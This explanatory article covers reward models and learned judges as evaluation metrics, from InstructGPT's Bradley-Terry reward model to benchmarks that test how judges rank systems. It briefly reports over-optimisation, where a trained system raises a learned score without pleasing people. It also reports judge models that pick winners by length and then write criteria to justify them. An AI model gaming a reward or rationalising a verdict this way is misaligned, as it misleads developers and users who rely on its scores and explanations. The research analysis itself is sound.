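# Reward models trained on human preferences as evaluation metrics for generative models

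## What is a reward model, and what did Ouyang et al. use theirs for?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output, such as a question and one answer to it, and returns a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between outputs, so that the outputs people prefer get higher numbers. In the best-known early example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used a reward model to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Researchers have since also used this kind of score as an evaluation metric, a measurement for comparing generative models, which are systems that write text or produce images, video and sound.

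Both jobs exist because many requests have no right answer that a program can check the way it can check a sum. A request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal has only better and worse answers, and most of what people ask of these systems is more like that. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, about 57 percent were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent were classification or question answering.

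People can judge such outputs, but they're slow and cost money, and every new version of a system has to be judged again. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) names the cost of human preference data as a practical limit on its use. So researchers look for substitutes, and for a long time they used formula metrics, which are scores that a program computes by a fixed rule.

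### The older substitutes

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in human reference translations, and penalizes translations that are too short. ROUGE (2004) similarly counts the word sequences and word pairs that a generated summary shares with human-written ones, emphasizing how much of the human text reappears.

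Images need different metrics, such as the CLIP score. CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its matching caption similar lists of numbers. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between those two lists, multiplied by 2.5. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it to judge captions without reference text. A system's score is the average over all its image-caption pairs, as *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) explains. Evaluators of text-to-image systems use the same calculation to judge the picture instead, by checking whether it fits its prompt.

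*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares whole collections of images. An image-recognition network processes real and generated images, and each collection is summarised by the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. FID is the distance between the two summaries, and a lower distance is better. It can't score a single image, and it doesn't use the prompt.

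Although CLIP and the network behind FID are also trained models, the metrics that use them belong with the formula metrics, because nobody trained either network on judgments of generated outputs and the rule applied on top never changes. The designers of all four metrics chose a rule first and could only check afterwards how well it matched people's opinions. Developers instead train a reward model to fit those opinions.

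### How Ouyang and colleagues built theirs

Ouyang et al. trained InstructGPT in three stages. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers that contractors had written, which produced a "supervised model". Then they collected comparisons between outputs and used them to train the reward model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the supervised model further. It wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted it towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from where it started.

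The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to compare outputs. It chose them with a screening test, which partly measured how often a candidate's rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from the labelers themselves. For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine outputs, rated each one from 1 to 7, and then ranked them from best to worst.

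One ranking yields many pairwise preferences, each a record that a person judged one of two outputs for the same prompt to be better. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 of them, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. Across the training set, that makes somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. The labeling interface encouraged labelers to record a tie when two outputs seemed equally good, but the team dropped ties before training. To save money, the team had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

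Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, each output could appear in K−1 separate updates, and the network overfitted within a single pass over the data, fitting the particular outputs in the training set and getting worse at predicting preferences between new ones. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch, so that the network scores each output once and reuses those scores in all the comparisons. A batch held 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons. Grouping the pairs this way took much less computation and greatly improved accuracy on unseen data.

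The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. A language model normally ends in a layer that converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next word. The team replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes much the same design as the default today, with a small linear layer that converts the internal state at the last token of the answer into a score. Ouyang and colleagues also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could potentially fit the validation data better, but their training was unstable and they needed far more computing power.

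In the main text, Ouyang et al. describe the reward model as starting from the supervised model. According to the appendix, the final one instead started from a GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and the choice made little difference.

### From choices to numbers

Labelers supply choices and the network has to supply numbers, so something must connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry; Zermelo had studied a similar model in 1929, as *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) recounts. Statisticians use it to build an overall ranking of, for example, sports teams from the results of individual matches. Every item has a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is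 written as e raised to a score r, this becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The chance that a person prefers A to B therefore depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For one prompt with K ranked outputs, the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

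$$L = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where r_preferred is the network's score for the output the labeler preferred in a pair, r_other is its score for the other one, and the sum runs over all the pairs in the ranking. Training lowers the average of L over all the prompts. The fraction in front averages over the pairs from one prompt. Without it, as Lambert points out, prompts with nine outputs would count for more than prompts with four merely because they yield more pairs.

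Suppose the network gives 1.2 to the output the labeler preferred and 0.2 to the other. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler had preferred the other output, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or 1.31. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the preferred output scores 3 points higher.

The loss also determines how strongly each pair influences the network during training. This influence equals the probability that the network gave to the option the labeler didn't choose. It is 0.27 in the example and would be 0.73 if the labeler had chosen the other option. Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no further influence, and training concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong.

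### What the score does not fix

Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same 0.73. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, shows more generally that adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A network could add 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and subtract 5 from the score of every answer to a tax law question, and it would fit the training data equally well, because labelers only compared answers to the same prompt.

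A score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and an answer about cooking that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than an answer about tax law that scores 1. Scores may well be comparable across prompts, since the network learned from many prompts at once, but the data don't guarantee it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the score isn't the probability that the answer is correct, and that anyone who needs that probability has to add a separate calibration step.

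Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing. Statisticians who rank sports teams have the same problem and choose the constant by convention, for instance by making all the scores sum to zero. Similarly, before reinforcement learning, Ouyang et al. shifted all scores by a constant so that the labelers' own demonstrations had a mean score of zero. A positive score then meant, loosely, "better than the average human-written answer". But they used one constant for the whole dataset, which doesn't correct for offsets that differ from prompt to prompt.

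*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions that the Bradley-Terry model also makes about people's preferences. The model does not allow ties or circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It gives an output the same score whatever the alternatives were, and it reduces every aspect of quality to one number.

When contractors labeled the training data for InstructGPT, they followed instructions to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". The reward model therefore reflected different priorities from those used to judge the finished system. Nobody could have seen this difference from the reward model's score, which shows only a total.

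### How well it predicted people's choices

To test the reward model, the team split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with each group as the test group. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy (± 0.4) and those of labelers in the held-out group with 69.6 percent (± 0.9), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Evaluators call this measure item-level agreement, which is how often a judge picks the same output as people do within a single pair.

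The drop of about three points is small, which suggests that the reward model learned something more general than the habits of particular labelers. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict other people's preferences, because the held-out group came from the same screened pool of about 40 people, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

The reward model's accuracies of 72.4 and 69.6 percent are close to the rate at which training labelers agreed with each other, 72.6 percent (± 1.5). In an earlier OpenAI study of summarization by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate. A model can exceed this agreement rate, because a judge that always sides with the majority will usually match a random labeler more often than a second random labeler would. If labelers split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them agree 73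 percent of the time, while the majority's choice matches a given labeler 84 percent of the time. If they are instead unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, both figures are about 73 percent. The paper doesn't report how the disagreements were spread across pairs. If labelers choose independently, the best possible accuracy was therefore somewhere between 73 and 84 percent, and the reward model's accuracy was at or just under the bottom of that range.

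Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, writes that the InstructGPT work contains "no evaluation of the reward model". This is wrong as stated, since the cross-validation is such an evaluation, but the broader criticism mostly holds. The cross-validation gets only one paragraph in the main text and one in an appendix. Ouyang et al. didn't compare their reward model with BLEU, ROUGE or the learned metrics that translation researchers already had, and they didn't test it on preference data from other projects.

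Gehrmann argues more broadly that reward models and evaluation metrics serve the same function, judging the quality of an output, but that the two research communities rarely read each other's work. In a citation analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations between the fields made up less than a tenth of the total. The fields were closer in the 2010s, when researchers trained translation and summarization systems by reinforcement learning with word-overlap metrics as the reward. BLEURT, a learned metric for text, appeared in 2020 as an evaluation tool, and other researchers tried it as a reward a year later.

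### The score as an in-house yardstick

Although Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model for training, they also used it to compare systems, on at least three occasions.

The most informative use of the reward model was to choose the supervised model. The standard way to decide when to stop training is to watch the loss on held-out demonstrations, and by that measure the supervised models began to overfit after one pass over the data. Ouyang et al. trained for 16 passes anyway, because both the reward model's score and human preference ratings kept improving. They picked the final models by reward score because they found that it predicted human preferences better than the held-out loss did. This is a small early example of a learned score working better than a fixed formula for choosing between systems, though the paper reports it in one sentence and gives no figures for the comparison.

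Ouyang et al. also needed fair baselines to compare with InstructGPT. For two of these, they fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, large public collections of language tasks with instructions. They chose among the versions saved during training, called checkpoints, by taking the one with the highest reward model score on a validation set of prompts. For FLAN, the score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and they took this as a sign that longer training was unlikely to improve the results with human judges.

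The third opponent was plain GPT-3 with a helpful piece of text in front of each request to nudge it into following instructions. To find that text, two of the authors, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes, and the winner was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward score. (Almeida won.)

In each of these cases the team scored the candidates on the same validation prompts, so it didn't compare scores from unrelated prompts. It used the scores only to narrow down the candidates and relied on human labelers for the main results. The labelers compared each system's outputs with those of a fixed baseline, the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, on prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training. The team then computed win rates, the share of prompts on which labelers preferred one system's output to another's.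 In direct comparisons, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time.

Basing the main result on the reward score would have been close to circular, because PPO had trained InstructGPT to raise that score. The team knew that a system can raise a learned score without pleasing people any better, a problem known as over-optimisation, and used the penalty in their reinforcement learning to limit it. They also used formula-based metrics, scoring translations with BLEU and summaries with ROUGE to check whether InstructGPT had lost any of GPT-3's older skills.

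The 2022 paper is a precedent for using reward scores as a private selection tool, with human judges making the final comparison. Using the scores publicly to rank systems is a later extension of its method. Ouyang et al.'s validation wasn't designed to support that use. It tested whether the reward model could pick the better of two outputs, mostly from their own supervised models, but not whether it could rank a set of different systems correctly.

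### Scalar models, written critiques and prompted judges

Reward models like InstructGPT's, which return only a number, are now often called scalar reward models. They are one kind of learned judge, a term for any model used to score outputs. They take little compute to run and can score an output without comparing it to another, but they don't explain their scores.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model, or a vision-language model for pictures, that follows plain-language instructions and has not been trained on preference data for the task. Lambert reprints a well-known example, the prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the model must judge two assistants' answers impartially, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not let the order or length of the answers sway it. It writes a short explanation, then chooses one assistant or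 declares a tie. Anyone with access to a strong model can set this up in an afternoon and change the criteria by rewriting the instructions.

Generative reward models combine features of scalar reward models and prompted judges. Developers train them on preference data, as they would a scalar model, but the output is text. The model writes a critique, or a list of criteria with a judgment on each, and then gives its final preference. The terminology is not settled, and Lambert, like Zhong and colleagues, treats generative reward models and prompted judges under one heading. For evaluation, the important difference is whether the judge has learned from people's choices on the task or only from its general training.

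Zhong and colleagues also describe implicit reward models. A language model trained with *Direct Preference Optimization* can be used to score an answer by how much more probable training has made that answer. These scores generally predict preferences less well than those of a purpose-built reward model.

The kind that predicts preferences best varies by test. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, compared all three on two collections of paired answers. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, while RM-Bench is designed to detect judges that favor style over content. The table shows the judge with the best average in each group.

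| Kind of judge | Best entrant | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | GPT-4o | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| Scalar reward model | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 67.3% |
| Generative reward model | STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 75.7% |

The scalar model is well ahead on the first test but last on the second. Chen and colleagues proposed the generative model in the table themselves. The prompted judges they tested all date from 2024, so current models would probably do better than the table shows for prompted judges.

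A written critique lets a reader check the reasons for a verdict, but those reasons may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues argue that if training rewards only the final verdict, a model can pick a winner from superficial cues such as length and then produce criteria that support the choice. They tested this on comparisons with reference judgments derived from human feedback. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised the accuracy of the final preference from 72.8 to 74.9 percent, but lowered the accuracy of judgments on individual criteria from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. When they also rewarded the model for getting the individual criteria right and guided it with reference criteria during training, the two figures rose to 76.7 and 65.8 percent, which still left about a third of the judgments on individual criteria wrong by the reference.

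## How does a score for one output become a ranking of systems, and how is that ranking checked?

A reward model scores one answer at a time. To compare systems overall, an evaluator has every system answer the same set of prompts, scores all the answers with the same reward model, and combines the scores into one figure per system. Most systems generate answers with some randomness, so a second run would give slightly different answers and figures.

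The last step, combining the scores, looks like bookkeeping, but it can change which system comes first.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest way to rank systems is by mean score. An evaluator can also use the win rate, which is how often one system's answer outscores another's. A third option is to fit a rating for each system by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the systems' wins and losses, as statisticians do with sports teams.

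Suppose system A scores 5, 0 and 0 on three prompts, and system B scores 1 on each. A has the higher mean, 1.67 against 1, but B has the higher win rate because it wins on two of the three prompts. A fitted rating also puts B ahead, because with only two systems the rating is the win rate on another scale.

Both rankings are defensible. A copywriter who generates many slogans and keeps the best one might want A, while a company that answers customers' questions would probably want B. A compromise is to convert each score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability and average the results. A's chances of being preferred on the three prompts are 0.98, 0.27 and 0.27, which average to 0.507, so A is narrowly ahead by this measure.

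Comparing every pair of systems takes 190 comparisons for 20 systems, so many benchmarks compare each system with one fixed baseline instead. The ranking can then depend on the choice of baseline. In the three-prompt example, B scores higher than A on two prompts. If the baseline scores 0.5 on every prompt, B beats it three times and A beats it once, so B ranks first. If the baseline scores 2, A still beats it once but B never does, so A ranks first.

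Fitted ratings do not depend on a single baseline. They work even when some systems were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them all. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, fitted ratings for nine systems using data on 33 of the 36 possible pairs. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous systems and vote for the better answer. Han and Kim counted a tie as half a win for each side. They also added half a win in each direction for every pair, so that a system that won all its comparisons would not get an infinite rating. The drawback of fitted ratings is that they assume one number describes each system's strength against all opponents.

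### What an average assumes

Bradley-Terry training only constrains the differences between scores for the same prompt, so all the scores for a prompt can shift by the same amount. These shifts cancel when two systems answer the same prompts, but not when they answer different ones, for instance because one system crashed on some prompts or a leaderboard replaced its prompts between releases. If a reward model gives low scores to all answers about tax law, a system that failed to answer the tax questions could rank higher as a result.

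In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people would choose the higher-scoring one, not how much better it is. A difference of 4 means they would choose it about 98 percent of the time. An answer with a spelling mistake might lose to a corrected copy that often, though few readers would care much about the mistake. A mean score still gives that difference four times the weight of a difference of 1.

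Training also does little to determine the size of large score differences, because pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely affect it. Yet these differences can dominate a mean score. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, point to the underlying mismatch: the loss covers only the ranking of two responses, but developers use the trained model to score any response.

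Developers can test whether reward scores work as ratings, as Meta did in 2023 for Llama 2-Chat, a chat model it had trained with its own reward models. Three annotators rated answers for helpfulness and safety on a 7-point scale. The reward scores followed these ratings well enough overall that Meta considered it reasonable to score an answer without comparing it to another.

Meta's reward models had an advantage over those trained on ordinary pairwise preferences. Their annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the loss pushed the scores further apart for pairs with a clear winner. The check covered only Meta's own models, so it doesn't show that other reward models' scores work as ratings.

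### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

The text benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a prompted judge and report how each system performs against a fixed baseline, rather than an average of raw scores.

In AlpacaEval, a strong language model such as GPT-4 judges two answers to each instruction, one from the tested system and one from a reference system. The score is the tested system's win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a preference-training paper that uses the benchmark, AlpacaEval's developers validated the judge against 20,000 human annotations. In version 2, the judge by default compares each system's answers with its own, because, according to *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo is both the default judge and the reference system that replaced text-davinci-003.

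The usual evidence for such a benchmark is that its ranking resembles Chatbot Arena's. AlpacaEval's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the Arena's, where 1 means an identical order. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for answer length, which raised the correlation to 0.98.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced the benchmark Arena-Hard and BenchBuilder, the procedure that produced it. BenchBuilder filters prompts from real users by seven qualities to keep those that make a good test. The developers also wanted high separability, meaning that the benchmark can tell many pairs of systems apart with confidence. They report 98.6 percent agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at $20 per evaluated system.

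A strong baseline makes it hard to compare weaker systems. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* leaves its AlpacaEval 2 results out of the main text because its models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were too close together. A similar problem appears in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests an 8-billion-parameter model and three versions of it trained with different reward models. On the second version of Arena-Hard, the four scored 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 out of 100, while on MT-Bench they ranged from 59.4 to 74.8.

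Researchers still use both benchmarks to compare training methods. Examples include a September 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues and a 5.2-point gain on AlpacaEval that Huo and colleagues reported in November 2025.

### From single verdicts to the order of systems

Item-level agreement, which the InstructGPT team measured for its reward model, is how often the judge and people prefer the same answer in a pair. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of whole systems matches the ranking by people, and it matters more for a benchmark. The two are related, but a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

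Suppose people prefer A's answer to B's on 60 percent of prompts. A judge matches them 65 percent of the time, and its errors are even-handed: it is wrong equally often whether people prefer A or B. The judge then picks A on 65 percent of the prompts where people prefer A and on 35 percent of those where they prefer B, so A's judged win rate is

$$0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.53$$

The judge puts the two systems in the right order, but A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 3. In general, if people prefer A on a share p of prompts and the judge matches them with probability a, the judged win rate w satisfies

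$$w - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A smaller lead takes more prompts to detect. The standard error of a win rate w over n prompts is √(w(1−w)/n), and a common rule is to trust a lead over 50% only if it is at least two standard errors. A 10-point lead reaches that threshold with about 100 human labels, and a 3-point lead with about 1,100 verdicts from the judge. At these sample sizes, random variation would still put the measured lead below the threshold about half the time. Detecting the lead four times out of five would take about twice as many labels or verdicts. The 1,100 verdicts may still cost less than 100 human labels.

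If the judge is biased towards one system, adding prompts doesn't remove the bias and can make a wrong ranking look more certain. For example, if A's true win rate against B is 53 percent and the bias lowers it by five points, the measured rate is 48 percent and B ranks above A.

Item-level agreement doesn't reveal this. Suppose a judge is wrong on 39 percent of the prompts where people prefer A and on 29 percent of those where they prefer B. It still agrees with people 65 percent of the time, as the even-handed judge does, but gives A a win rate of 48 percent. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *JuStRank* for testing judges by the rankings they produce. Earlier tests checked single responses or pairs without regard to which system had written them, so they overlooked biases towards particular systems. Presentation may be one source of such bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM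 Judge?* (2026) warns that a simple count of the wins a judge awards reflects length and formatting as much as quality.

A judge that treats every system alike can still rank them in the wrong order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that such consistency is enough to recover the ranking when the judge marks answers on two levels, such as right and wrong, but not when there are three or more. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points, and the judge scores them all correctly except that it gives 2 points to those that deserve 1. A system whose answers all deserve 1 point then gets an average of 2. Another system, with 60 percent of its answers deserving 2 points and 40 percent deserving 0, gets the 1.2 it deserves. The judge ranks the first system higher, although the second is better.

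Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement by having five language models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that each had a human vote. Item-level agreement was low for all five. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Han and Kim compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 pairs among the nine systems, the two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each reversed 2. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each reversed 6, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, compared with an average of 18 for a random order. The median τ was 0.67, although they had preregistered the hypothesis that it would exceed 0.8.

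Nine systems are too few for τ alone to show whether a judge's errors are random or biased in one direction. Han and Kim ran a more informative test on 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner. They drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons and checked which sample sizes were enough for a judge to pick that winner reliably. No sample size was enough for Sonnet on 6 of the pairs, for Opus on 8 or for Luna on 16. On these pairs, the judge gave the human winner a win rate below 50 percent or too close to it, which is what a consistent bias would produce.

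Haiku and Flash-Lite, by contrast, needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight. This seems to contradict the calculation above, in which the judge needed eleven times as many prompts as people did. The results may differ because the calculation counts every disagreement with a voter as the judge's error. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in A's favor on every prompt. A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with only 60 percent of individual votes, but it gives A a win rate of 100 percent, so a handful of prompts is enough to find the winner.

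Systems of similar quality are harder to rank correctly. If people prefer A on only 52 percent of prompts, a bias toward B of just over half a percentage point is enough for the judge with 65 percent agreement to reverse the order. A correlation of 0.98 across a leaderboard of both weak and strong systems is little evidence that a judge can rank such close pairs, which developers face whenever they compare two versions of the same model. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the standard tests of judges for this reason and uses pairs of systems that are closer in capability.

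Agreement with human rankings also depends on the subject. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that, for marketing ideas, judges' rankings of models typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

### The human ceiling

As with OpenAI's contractors, disagreement among people limits how often any judge can match them. For Anthropic's HH data, an early public collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63 percent. They also analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged the same pairs of answers. For 46 percent of the pairs, each answer had at least one person who preferred it. People disagreed much less about harmlessness, judging 87 percent of pairs unanimously.

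The ceiling on accuracy therefore depends on which pairs are in the test. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2-Chat matched annotators on 81 percent of pairs where they had called one answer "significantly better", but on only 55 percent where they had seen a negligible difference or were unsure. It averaged 63 percent. A test with more of the easy pairs would have raised that average, so accuracies from different test sets aren't comparable.

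The ceiling on agreement with voters applies mainly to single items. Over many prompts, individual voters' quirks average out, so a judge that matches barely two thirds of votes can still rank systems almost exactly as the voters do.

Model judges often agree with each other more than people do, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. When Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles, two reasoning models agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the human raters. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena's team in which twelve judges assessed the same comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time.

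Three of Han and Kim's judges all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8 percent of comparisons, whereas independent errors would have produced 3.5 percent. Each comparison had only one vote, so Han and Kim couldn't tell whether the judges shared a bias or the voter had made an unusual choice. Unusual votes probably explain a good part of this shared disagreement, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which of two systems was better, out of 23.

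A benchmark's reference labels may come from a model. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to label more than 18,000 pairs. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4's labels agreed with human annotators 75 percent of the time for helpfulness and 78 percent for harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84 percent on the helpfulness pairs, so it matched GPT-4's labels more often than people did. Part of its score may therefore reflect similarity to GPT-4.

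### Ties and calibration

Reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so comparing scores produces a winner even where people see no difference. Prompted judges can return a tie. Han and Kim showed the judges each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted or either was a tie. Depending on the judge, 12 to 22 percent of comparisons were recorded as ties.

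Counting a tie as half a win pulls the win rate towards 50 percent. Leaving ties out raises the judge's apparent accuracy if the ties were the difficult cases. Human voters also declare ties, and Han and Kim dropped these from their sample, so their results cover only comparisons in which the voter had a preference. A tie may also reflect the prompt more than the systems, since a strong and a weak system can both answer an easy question correctly.

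A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. When it gives one output a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people prefer that output about 70 percent of the time.

In the example where people split 60 to 40 on every prompt, a calibrated reward model would score A's answers 0.41 higher than B's each time, because σ(0.41) is 0.60. Counting wins gives A a win rate of 100 percent, which puts the systems in the right order but greatly exaggerates the lead. Averaging the probabilities gives the true figure of 60 percent, but only if the reward model is calibrated for the particular systems being compared. A reward model that overrates one system and underrates another may still look well calibrated over the whole dataset.

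A reward model's confidence also helps identify unreliable verdicts. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces a spread of possible scores for each answer. Its accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs was 80.8 percent, and rose to 88.1 percent when they discarded the 30 percent of pairs on which the model was least certain. A benchmark that discarded its least certain pairs would lose many of the prompts on which the systems are close, which could change the ranking.

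### How researchers test reward models

Two benchmarks for reward models, RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations, test different things. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must give the best of four answers the highest score, so random guessing would get 25 percent of these prompts right. This is harder than choosing between two answers. A model that scored the best answer above each wrong one 90 percent of the time, independently, would get only 73 percent of these prompts right.

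The prompts fall into six domains: factuality, precise instruction following (such as answering without the letter u), math, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. In the ties domain, a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers. The reward model must score all of them above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

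RewardBench 2 mostly decides which answers count as good by whether they are correct or follow instructions. For example, two language models had to agree that an answer was accurate, or a program checked that it followed the instruction. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model recognizes good answers, which is not quite the same as predicting people's choices.

The best model in Malik and colleagues' results is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.1 percent overall but only 66.3 percent on precise instruction following. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5 percent as a prompted judge. Wang and colleagues' September 2026 comparison, which isn't a full leaderboard, has no score above 78.2 percent. Scores under the same name aren't always comparable. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain and sets aside 500 of the other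 cases to develop its method.

Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. For reinforcement learning, the scores separated poor reward models from decent ones but not decent ones from good ones. Neither experiment tested whether a reward model ranks different systems correctly.

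*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges such as reward models rank systems as people do. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 preferences from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users, who compared answers from 20 systems. A separate part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all checked for correctness. On the human preferences, the paper measures each judge's accuracy on single pairs, excluding ties, and compares its ranking of the 20 systems with the human ranking. It also reports a Brier score, which is the average squared error of the judge's probabilities about how the systems rank, with 0 being perfect.

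The table shows some of their results. The third column is calculated from the Kendall's τ they report, and the names in brackets are the benchmarks whose instructions the prompted judges received.

| Judge | Accuracy on single pairs | System pairs in the wrong order, of 190 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several prompted judges combined (Arena-Hard) | 68.6% | 12 | 0.05 |
| Athene-RM-70B, a reward model | 66.6% | 17 | 0.07 |
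| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 (Arena-Hard) | 65.7% | 9 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (AlpacaEval) | 65.3% | 26 | 0.12 |
| Starling-RM-34B, a reward model | 62.9% | 31 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 (Arena-Hard) | 62.6% | 14 | 0.07 |

In these results, a judge's accuracy on single output pairs hardly predicts how well it ranks systems. The last two judges are almost equally accurate, but one misorders more than twice as many pairs of systems as the other. A judge's instructions also affect its ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misordered 27 pairs of systems with AlpacaEval's instructions and 11 with Arena-Hard's, while its accuracy on single output pairs rose by only two points.

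These judges are from 2024. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has the highest accuracy on PPE's human preferences, at 70.6 percent. That is a small gain in two years, perhaps partly because voters disagree with each other.

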